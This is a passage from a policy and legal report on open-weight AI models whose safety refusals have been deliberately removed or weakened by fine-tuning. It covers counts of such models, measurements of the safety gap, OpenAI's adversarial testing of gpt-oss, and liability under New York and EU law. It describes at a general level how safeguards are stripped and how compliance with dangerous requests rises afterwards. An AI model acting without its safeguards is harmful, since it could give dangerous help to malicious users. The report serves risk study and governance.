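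Newer tallies use fewer search terms and are harder to compare. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a story from the American radio network NPR, reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, based on three common labels.

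10a Labs found that 61% of the accounts that altered models had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. A host that wanted altered models to carry warnings could start with those accounts. Taking files down would achieve less. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its 936 files persist elsewhere.

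None of these counts is exact. 10a Labs had an AI model sort 17,727 search results and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which can also describe a model with its safeguards intact. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead traced which models and training data each model came from, and identified 11,598 "uncensored" models. But that count covers every model without safeguards, including some that never had any. The most popular one, with more than 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no safeguards to remove because its developer had published it without any moderation.

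The searches also miss private copies, models on other sites, and models whose makers don't disclose that they removed safeguards. If B had uploaded the altered chatbot model without mentioning that its refusals had been removed, a search for "uncensored" would not have found it.

### What downloads show

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in the 2025 count. At the time, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million on its own.

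Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time, adding hundreds to the total. The total can also understate how many people use a model, because Firm C could download B's model once and serve thousands of customers with it. Above all, the total doesn't show what people do with the model, since downloads by a novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster all count the same.

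Software built on altered models gives a better idea of how people use them. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. This category included tools for fraud and hacking, but also content that depended on the absence of safeguards. 10a Labs called the rest ambiguous because they could serve good or bad purposes. Few of the projects seem popular. Together they had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, an average of about seven each.

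New projects of this kind began to multiply in mid-2025, several months before the surge in altered models. 10a Labs concludes that developers of these applications respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models exist. If so, another thousand altered models might increase misuse only slightly, but one that anyone can install with a single command might increase it considerably.

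Lin and colleagues looked for commercial and criminal use of models without safeguards. They found 52 web applications running on such models, many for erotic role-play, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. The applications breached the licences of at least a quarter of the open models they used, which supports doubts that licences can restrain anyone.

Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, measured use more directly by scanning the internet for computers that run open models and accept outside connections. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,000 of them in 130 countries, operating outside the safeguards and monitoring that large platforms provide by default. Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* adds that the researchers identified hundreds of cases where somebody had explicitly removed the guardrails. Even a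 thousand such cases would equal less than 0.6% of the computers. The scan could not detect models on private machines, where people who want to hide their activity are more likely to run them. But the results suggest that many operators, like Firm C, never added a guard.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, and the SafeGene experiments later showed it too.

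The effect is hard to predict. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared Meta's own models with versions that other people had fine-tuned. The table shows the share of each model's test answers that were toxic (abusive or hateful).

| Version | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's base model | 9.3% | 7.8% |
| Meta's chat model | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuned by the researchers | 5.8% | 7.3% |
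| Fine-tuned by others for general use | 6.0% | 4.0% and 5.5% |
| Advertised as uncensored | 10.0% | – |

Meta's training had reduced the toxicity of Llama-3.1 from 7.8% to 4.1%. The researchers' fine-tuning raised it to 7.3%, undoing more than four fifths of the improvement. Yet their fine-tuned version of Llama-2 was slightly less toxic than Meta's chat model, so a firm has to test its own fine-tuned model to know what effect the fine-tuning had. Toxic language is only one kind of harm, and a model can explain how to commit a crime without using any.

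Nobody knows how many models have lost safeguards this way, because their makers have no reason to label them. Hugging Face hosts so many fine-tuned models that accidental losses could easily outnumber deliberate ones.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that if a firm unknowingly weakens a model's safeguards and then publishes the model or offers it as an online service, malicious users can take advantage. The firm that fine-tuned a model on medical notes would then be in the same position as B, although, unlike B, it did not choose to weaken the safeguards.

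### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured the safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They studied ten models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

The ideal test would put realistic questions about weapons to each model and have experts mark the answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They combined two safer measurements instead:

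dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related science that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it agrees to answer.

In the Llama family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. When the researchers removed the safeguards, accuracy hardly changed, but compliance with dangerous requests rose from typically less than 5% to as much as 95%.

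If both the smallest and the largest model comply with 5% of requests before alteration and 95% after it, the smallest model's score rises from 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.03, to 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52. The largest model's score rises from about 0.04 to about 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe with their safeguards on, but the larger one is much more dangerous without them because it knows more. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish would miss this difference.

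In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 models altered to remove their refusals complied with 50 unsafe requests 80% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. Altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion. A model's size seems to affect how much knowledge it contains, but not how readily it complies once its refusals are gone.

The safety gap is only a rough guide to danger. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, which would make their score too high. They also used the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to these questions scores 46%, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect very little knowledge. One of the two methods Dombrowski and colleagues used to remove safeguards also reduced the quality of the models' answers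 to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, which the formula doesn't account for. The other method left quality almost unchanged.

The pattern held in both families, but the models date from 2024. Today's best open-weight models are far more capable, so if the pattern still holds, their gaps are probably larger.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published it in August 2025. They first trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, until it refused almost nothing, then trained further versions to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to build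 a comparable model from scratch.

To measure the safety gap, Dombrowski and colleagues examined what a model could already do once it stopped refusing. OpenAI examined that as well as what someone could teach a model to do.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the tests were meant to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

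For the first question, Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. For the second question, they compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

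On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse than o3 on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. On one written test about the stages of making a biological threat, the published version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the experts' level of about 20%. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

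OpenAI's data filtering removed roughly half of the biology text from some of the model's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Every altered version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed every task unless the researchers gave them hints.

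OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the testing and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues also found that, on most of the biology tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. They write that the results contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss, so OpenAI considered evidence about the altered model while it could still decide against publication, as a duty to test would require.

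The comparison with other open models was a little unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same dangerous training and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The results could also be too reassuring, because the training data was fairly small, the model had only simple tools, and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Attackers may since have found better methods without publishing them.

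The results apply to one model in August 2025. A year later, Z.AI warned about how well GLM-5.3 could exploit software flaws, so no developer could now rely on OpenAI's tests to justify releasing its own model.

### What other developers have tested

Few other developers have published anything comparable. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public documents in 2025 and found that Meta said it had assessed the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but did not give its methods or results. Alibaba had published a short test of how often Qwen-2.5 complied with harmful requests, apparently with its safeguards on. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for its R1 model.

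Companies have since described their testing mostly in general terms. Google told the Financial Times in May 2026 that its open models undergo "rigorous internal safety evaluations prior to launch". A person close to Meta said that the company assesses what its models can do and withholds any it considers a catastrophic risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. Neither statement makes clear whether the company tests its models after removing their refusals.

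By Bovens's definition, statements like these do little to make a company accountable. A regulator or a court would need to know which version the company tested, how hard it tried to make that version dangerous, and what result would have stopped the release.

### Evidence of harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Stability AI's founder described this danger in 2022, when the company left nude images out of its training data.

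Offenders' preference for these models suggests that safeguards make hosted services harder to misuse, although NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots to make such images. The finding doesn't show how much less of this material there would be without open-weight models, or how often language models contribute to other crimes. The image itself is the harm, whereas someone who gets an answer about a weapon still has to obtain materials, do the work correctly and avoid being caught.

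The evidence about language models is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that a person in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended software for removing safeguards to another who wanted help with scam calls. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about altered models, but not that anybody was hurt or that the person in the chat room couldn't have found the same information elsewhere.

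Not everyone who uses such models has bad intentions. A terrorism researcher told NPR that police may use them to simulate attacks.

In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues write that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious it is remains limited. This covers AI in general, not only models whose safeguards have been removed. Much of their evidence on cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Since companies can monitor only the models they host, known cases will tend to involve hosted models, even if criminals use models run elsewhere just as often.

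For biological weapons, researchers have to rely on experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial that tried to measure such help directly. Among 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

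This trial is better evidence about practical danger than a written test. An altered gpt-oss from the same period could outscore experts on paper, so a high written score does not show that a novice could do the work. But a trial with 153 people can miss a moderate effect, and this one provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may know what to ask and how to use the answer. Because the models it tested are now well over a year old, it gives some reassurance about open models no better than those of mid-2025, and much less about the best ones available today.

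### Marginal risk

Developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that its marginal risk is low, because the model adds little to what people can already do. That risk depends on what the model is compared with. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing compared with a web search that gives the same explanation, but it could add a great deal compared with years of training as a locksmith.

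Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, it assumed that attackers could get past a hosted model's safeguards. If those safeguards improve, attackers have fewer alternatives to an open model, and the open model's marginal risk rises even though the model has not changed.

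A low marginal risk can be misleading when many developers use it to justify their releases. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks a serious danger, and the best open model scores 40. If seven developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points more than the last, the final one scores 61. Each could truthfully say that its release added very little, but together they would have reached the dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what else exists.

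The problem becomes more pressing as open models catch up with closed ones. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Benchmarks may miss important differences, and the gap may be longer for some dangerous skills. But if a closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, three months is little time for defenders to repair them before anyone can download a similarly capable model and remove its refusals.

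The first open-weight model to reach a new level of dangerous ability therefore carries most of the marginal risk. GLM-5.3 may have been the first to reach a new level in hacking. A developer that publishes an equally capable model a month later can reasonably say it has added much less risk.

If developers can compare their models with those they expect from competitors, two companies with equally dangerous models could each justify publishing by pointing out that the other is about to do so. A developer should therefore compare its model only with those that people can download on the day of release. It would also need a limit on absolute risk, because the comparison becomes easier to pass each time somebody else publishes a dangerous model.

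## Liability for injury after a safety guard is removed

A developer can weigh a release carefully and still be sued when somebody gets hurt. Courts have hardly begun to consider AI models whose safeguards have been removed, but injured workers have been suing machine makers for decades over guards that their employers took off. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has decided enough of these cases to give a fair idea of how judges might reason about such models.

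### Defective products

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the business that supplied a dangerous product, even if the two never dealt with each other. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* quotes the basic American rule from a standard summary of the law. The rule covers anyone in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" products, so it may cover a company that gives its product away. Someone who sells a used car to a neighbour is not in that business, so only ordinary negligence law applies.

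A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, like a faulty bottle that explodes in a waitress's hand. The maker is liable for such a defect no matter how careful it was. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective. D's complaint against Firm A would concern design or warnings, because B downloaded exactly the files that A meant to publish.

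In a New York design-defect case, the jury weighs the product's risks against its usefulness and cost. Chief Judge DiFiore explained in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019) that jurors consider how likely the product is to hurt someone and whether a safer version would still work at a reasonable price. They also consider whether the injured person knew of the danger and could have avoided it by taking care.

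### Owners who alter a machine

In 1971 a plastic-moulding machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had been in the job for about three weeks. The machine had a safety gate and switches that kept it from running while the gate was open. Robinson's employer, Plastic Jewel, wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole in the gate's window to let the cord through. The hole was about 6 by 14 inches, large enough for a hand to fit through while the machine was running.

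The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, knew about the practice. Its representatives had seen the same holes in other machines at the factory. It had complained to Plastic Jewel about them in writing but refused to change the design. A jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice.

The Court of Appeals overturned that verdict. Chief Judge Cooke's opinion in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980) holds that a manufacturer must supply a product that is safe when it leaves its hands, but need not design one that nobody can abuse. If a third party later destroys a key safety feature, the manufacturer is not responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Lawyers call this the substantial-modification defence. Cooke feared that any other rule would make manufacturers liable for every injury their products caused.

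Judge Fuchsberg dissented, pointing out that this was the fourth machine Plastic Jewel had bought and altered in the same way. An expert had described two changes, one costing $200 and the other $400 to $500, that would have made the $28,000 machine safe for stringing beads. Fuchsberg thought Reed-Prentice was negligent because it supplied a machine to a customer it knew would misuse it, and because it did not warn the workers.

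*Robinson* would help A considerably. In New York, a developer that could foresee the removal of its safeguards may still not be liable for its design if the person who removed them did so deliberately, as B did. Fuchsberg's approach also fits A less well than it fits Reed-Prentice, because Reed-Prentice knew which customer would cut the hole, while A knew only that somebody would remove the safeguards.

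The comparison isn't perfect, though. The moulding machine could not have injured Robinson with its gate intact, but a model may still answer some dangerous questions with all its refusals in place. Reed-Prentice also objected to the hole, whereas a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence gives everyone permission to change them.

### Guards that come off

The same court treated a removable guard differently in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986). Pablo Lopez was operating a forklift without its overhead guard when a roll of paper fell on his head. According to the lower court's opinion, his employer had a rule against the job he was doing, but a shipping clerk had told him to do it.

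The forklift's manufacturer relied on *Robinson*, but the Court of Appeals let the claim go ahead because there was evidence that the company had "purposefully manufactured" the forklift to be usable without the guard. A jury therefore had to decide whether the forklift was reasonably safe as sold. In its 1985 decision in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.*, the New York Appellate Division had contrasted the removable guard with the hole in *Robinson*, which permanently destroyed the gate and which nobody could think the manufacturer had intended.

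A movable guard does not necessarily mean that the manufacturer intended people to work without it. In *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery*, the guard was hinged so that workers could clean the machine. The injured operator could not use the *Lopez* exception because no evidence showed that the machine worked better without the guard or that its maker had designed it to be used that way.

Stable Diffusion's first filter resembles the forklift guard because Stability AI told users they could readily adjust it. Apple's adjustable safety adapters would resemble the guard even more if a company published them with the model.

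Refusal training looks more like the gate in *Robinson*, because B had to alter A's model to remove it. D's lawyers could reply that developers publish weights so that people can alter them. But under *Barnes* they would probably need evidence that A intended people to use the model without refusals, such as an advertisement promoting how easily the refusals could be removed.

Even then, D would win under *Lopez* only by persuading a jury that the product was not reasonably safe. A security firm may need a model that answers questions about attacks, and a jury could decide that a removable safeguard was a sensible way to serve such customers.

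### Guards that wear out

A firm that weakens a model's refusals by accident differs from Plastic Jewel, which knew what it was doing. The closest New York case concerns a farmer, Peter Smith, whose post-hole digger had a plastic shield over a rotating joint. The shield hit the ground when he drilled deeply, and after about four years it was too damaged to stay on, so he took it off. A new one cost $40, but he expected that to break too. He later lent the digger to a friend. The joint caught the jacket of the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, and severed her arm.

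The companies that made and sold the digger argued that Smith had substantially modified it. Judge Abdus-Salaam's opinion in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014) rejects this defence because it protects only a product that was safe when sold, and a jury could find that the shield was badly designed from the start. Engineers had known that the shield sometimes touched the ground but had never tested how much contact it could withstand.

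The jury awarded Bowers about $8.8 million. It put 35% of the fault on the distributor, 30% on the manufacturer, 30% on the farmer and the rest on her stepfather and the dealer. Judge Smith, who shared the farmer's surname, dissented. He thought the farmer should pay because the farmer had ignored clear warnings and thrown the shield away.

Developers expect people to fine-tune open-weight models. If training on medical notes weakens a model's refusals and a patient is injured as a result, the patient could argue that the refusals were already defective when the developer published the model. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a developer that never tested for this would find it hard to defend that omission.

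The patient would also have to show that a safer design was possible. Bowers's expert proposed a steel shield, or a digger that would not run without its guard. Developers have no proven equivalent. The Court of Appeals also did not accept that every safety device must last as long as the machine. But ordinary fine-tuning does less damage to safeguards than a deliberate attack, so a method that failed against a determined modifier might still be good enough for the firm with the medical notes. A jury could reasonably expect a developer to use it.

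### The duty to warn

A manufacturer that escapes liability for its design can still be liable for failing to warn. In 1993, 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost his right hand and lower forearm in a grocery store's meat grinder after the store had removed its guard. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with the guard but without a warning about removing it. The company then learned that many buyers were taking the guards off, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders.

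A jury found that Hobart should have warned Liriano. It assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a second jury then found Liriano one-third responsible. If the two companies split the remaining two-thirds in the same proportion, Hobart was liable for about 3% of the total.

In the federal appeals court's *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998), Judge Calabresi asked the New York Court of Appeals whether a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn even when *Robinson* ruled out a design claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York court held that it could. It reasoned that nobody can design a machine to withstand every future alteration, but a manufacturer can often warn about the alterations it expects, at much lower cost.

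The federal court upheld the verdict the following year. Calabresi observed that a worker may see that a grinder is dangerous without knowing that a guard exists. A warning would tell the worker that there was a safer way to do the job.

The duty to warn has limits. In *Barnes*, the operator already knew the danger from experience, so he would have learned nothing from a warning. In *Scardefield v. Telsmith, Inc.* (1999), the Appellate Division refused to apply *Liriano* to a manufacturer whose position differed from Hobart's. Hobart had known that its customers routinely removed guards.

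Law Journal Newsletters' *Recovering Under the Theory of Failure to Issue Post-Sale Warnings* (2004) explains that manufacturers have a duty to warn after a sale because they are in the best position to learn how people use and adapt their products. This is only partly true of open-weight developers. They cannot see what people do with private copies, but so many altered models are openly listed on Hugging Face that developers would find it hard to claim they didn't know people were altering their models.

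A good warning on A's download page would say that fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, that anyone who changes the model should test it again, and that a guard model is available. It would take almost no effort to add and could prevent an accident at the firm with the medical notes. It would do less for D, because B already knew that the refusals were gone and C never visited A's page.

A manufacturer must sometimes also warn about another company's product. In *In the Matter of Eighth Judicial District Asbestos Litigation* (2016), Judge Abdus-Salaam applied this duty to a maker of valves that needed asbestos parts from other suppliers to work as intended. D would struggle to rely on that decision because A's model works as intended without B's changes.

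### Optional safety equipment

Some manufacturers let the buyer decide whether to include a safety device. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (New York Court of Appeals, 1999), a reversing school bus hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's bus yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed. Her employer had turned it down because people living near the yard already complained about noise, and had told drivers to sound the horn instead.

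The court held that the bus was not defective without the alarm. A manufacturer has this defence if the buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows the safety device is available. The product must also have normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the device, and the buyer must be able to judge the risks of going without it.

DiFiore's opinion in *Fasolas* addresses whether the defence applies when the buyer passes the product on to others. Elias Fasolas died when a small tree came through the open front of a loader he had rented. The manufacturer sold a protective door for $800 to $1,000, but the rental company had not bought it. The lower courts decided that the defence could never apply to a product bought for rental. The Court of Appeals disagreed, reasoning that a rental company may know its customers and can refuse to rent a machine for the wrong job, and ordered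 a new trial.

A guard model that the developer offers as a separate download is optional equipment of this kind. Suppose a bank downloads A's model to sort invoices, reads about the guard and decides it doesn't need one. A would have a good defence if that decision later led to an injury.

A's defence against a claim based on C's app would be much weaker, because C found the model on B's page under a different name and may never have heard of A's guard. In a similar case about a truck, published by the New York Courts in 2021, the buyer testified that he "didn't know" he could have had a reversing alarm, and this put the defence in doubt.

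Open release makes such gaps in knowledge likely. The bus manufacturer dealt with a company president who had more than 30 years' experience, whereas anyone with an internet connection can get A's model. A could require people to confirm, before downloading the model, that they had read about the guard, but that would not reach those who got a copy from B.

### AI models as products

All these decisions concern machines. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, and they have long been reluctant to apply product liability to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a reference book to identify wild mushrooms, ate some and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product.

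In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims about the app's design proceed, but not claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The judge also let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. D could try the same argument against A. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and judges elsewhere need not follow it.

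D's injury falls close to the line between the two cases. D would complain that C sold an app with nothing to stop it from giving wrong figures for a painkiller, and this seems better described as a complaint about design than about a wrong statement. The figure resembles a wrong statement in a mushroom guide, but a book does not choose its answer to suit each reader and cannot refuse to give one.

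Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also hold a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer substantially changed a system. The White House's 2026 framework instead favors shielding developers.

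### D's claim in New York

D's strongest claim would be against C. The app had no guard when C sold it, so C could not argue that someone altered it after the sale. If a New York court did not treat the app as a product, D could still sue for negligence, because a careful company would have tested a health app before offering it to the public. C might persuade a jury to reduce the award if D should have read the dose on the packet.

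B might not count as a business that distributes products, especially if B made no money from the altered model. If so, D could sue B only for negligence and would have to show that B owed a duty of care to strangers who used someone else's app. A clear label saying that the refusals had been removed would help B's defense and weaken C's.

A would probably defeat a design claim, because B deliberately removed the refusals. D could argue under *Lopez* that A made its guard model easy to leave out, but the refusals would have stopped the answer even without the guard. D's argument would be much stronger if A had relied on the guard alone.

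D would also have to describe a safer model that A could have published. Leaving out information about painkillers would have made the model much less useful to doctors. D might say that A should have kept the weights on its own computers, but a court could regard a hosted service as a different product.

D's remaining claim is that A failed to warn. New York law allows such a claim in principle, but D would have to show that a warning would have changed what happened. It might have if B's page had linked to A's and C had read there that altered versions need a guard. Even then, *Liriano* suggests that A's share of the fault would be small.

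Courts in another state might protect A less, because under the usual American rule an alteration shields a manufacturer from liability only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product, a status that is in question in American law. It replaces a 1985 law and covers AI systems, whether downloaded or used online. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

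According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. If D's country misses the deadline, D generally can't sue a private company under the Directive alone, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A model that A published in November would fall under the older rules, which do not mention software. A health app that C launched in January would fall under the new rules.

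According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product. If the main manufacturer builds in a defective component that makes the product defective, the component's maker is also liable. An AI model inside an app could be such a component.

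The Directive makes an exception for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Supplying a model free of charge does not by itself make the activity non-commercial. The effect on open-weight developers is roughly this:

| How the model reaches the public | Does the Directive cover its developer? |
|---|---|
| Volunteers publish it under an open-source licence and earn nothing from it | No |
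| A company gives it away to win customers for its paid services | Probably, but courts have yet to decide |
| A company publishes the weights but restricts how people may use them | Probably, because this may not count as open source |
| A developer charges for the model, or collects personal data in return and uses it for unrelated purposes | Yes |

A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is still liable for the product. It cannot pass a claim under the Directive back to the volunteers.

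Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. EUbusiness describes this as a rule for companies that repair or upgrade goods. DataGuidance says it also covers software changes, including those that result from an AI system's continuous learning.

The original manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the manufacturer loses this protection if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. Businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

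### D's claim in Europe

C would again be the easiest to sue. It sold the app under its own name, so it is a manufacturer, and under the Directive it doesn't matter whether C knew what B had done. C could argue that a bad answer doesn't make software defective, but it would probably lose. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new Directive also excludes pure information, but an app that produces advice on request is software, which the Directive covers.

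If B sold the altered model or used it to promote a business, B would probably count as a manufacturer under the Directive. If B was a hobbyist who gave it away, the Directive probably would not apply, and D would have to prove fault under national law. B could then face a more lenient rule than the company that failed to notice, even though B did most to cause the injury.

The hosting site is unlikely to be liable under the Directive if it only stored B's files. Online platforms can be liable for defective products only in limited circumstances, such as when they present themselves as the seller.

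A's liability is the hardest to predict. A would argue that its model was safe when published and that B created the defect. D could reply that B's changes were within A's control, because the Directive treats a manufacturer as in control of modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and a permissive licence authorises any change.

A court may not read the Directive so broadly. Under its preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's software merely by making it technically possible to connect that software. A licence goes further, but it gives general permission in advance and doesn't approve any particular change. It would be odd to treat A as controlling work that it never saw and could not stop. A licence that forbade the removal of safeguards would make A's position safer, even if A could never enforce it against B.

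B could also argue that its change was not a substantial modification and so did not make it a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other test, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. A careful developer will have foreseen the removal of refusals and tested for it, so on a literal reading B's change might not be substantial. The argument would be less likely to protect B if it had published the model commercially under its own name, which can make someone a manufacturer anyway.

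A could still argue that the defect did not exist when it published the model, so its careful assessment would not automatically make it liable. But a court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect an open-weight model to stay safe after changes that its developer predicted. If the court decided that they are, and therefore held A's model defective, A could not reduce what it owed D on the ground that B contributed to the injury. A could only try to recover some of the money from B or C afterwards.

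## Legal duties of AI developers and modifiers

A court can award D compensation only after the overdose. Legislators in Europe and three American states have also created duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as assessing a model's risks and publishing the results. Most of these duties fall on the organisation that trained the model. When B removes the refusals, Firm A generally keeps its duties for the original model, and nobody takes on equivalent duties for the altered one.

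### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Whoever develops such a model and places it on the European market under its own name is the model's "provider". Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, offering a model as a free download counts as placing it on the market if the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity. This applies wherever the developer is located, so A would be a provider if it published its model from Ohio to attract customers for its paid services.

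Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly those as capable as the most advanced models and able to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

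The provider of a highly capable model can argue to the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for taking it out of the systemic-risk category. This rule suits open-weight models, because their abilities remain after someone removes the refusals. The provider may still count safeguards towards its duty to reduce risk, although a safeguard that people can remove in minutes should not count for much.

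The duty to assess and reduce risk lasts for the model's whole life, including while it is in use. If the provider fine-tunes the model again, the Commission treats the result as the same model. A would therefore have to keep updating its risk assessment after publishing the weights, for example when somebody discovers an easier way to undo refusals.

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, providers should use safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the model is released. This standard is demanding for open-weight models because no known form of refusal training reliably meets it. The Code's duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends once the developer publishes them. Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines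 and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

### The open-source exemption

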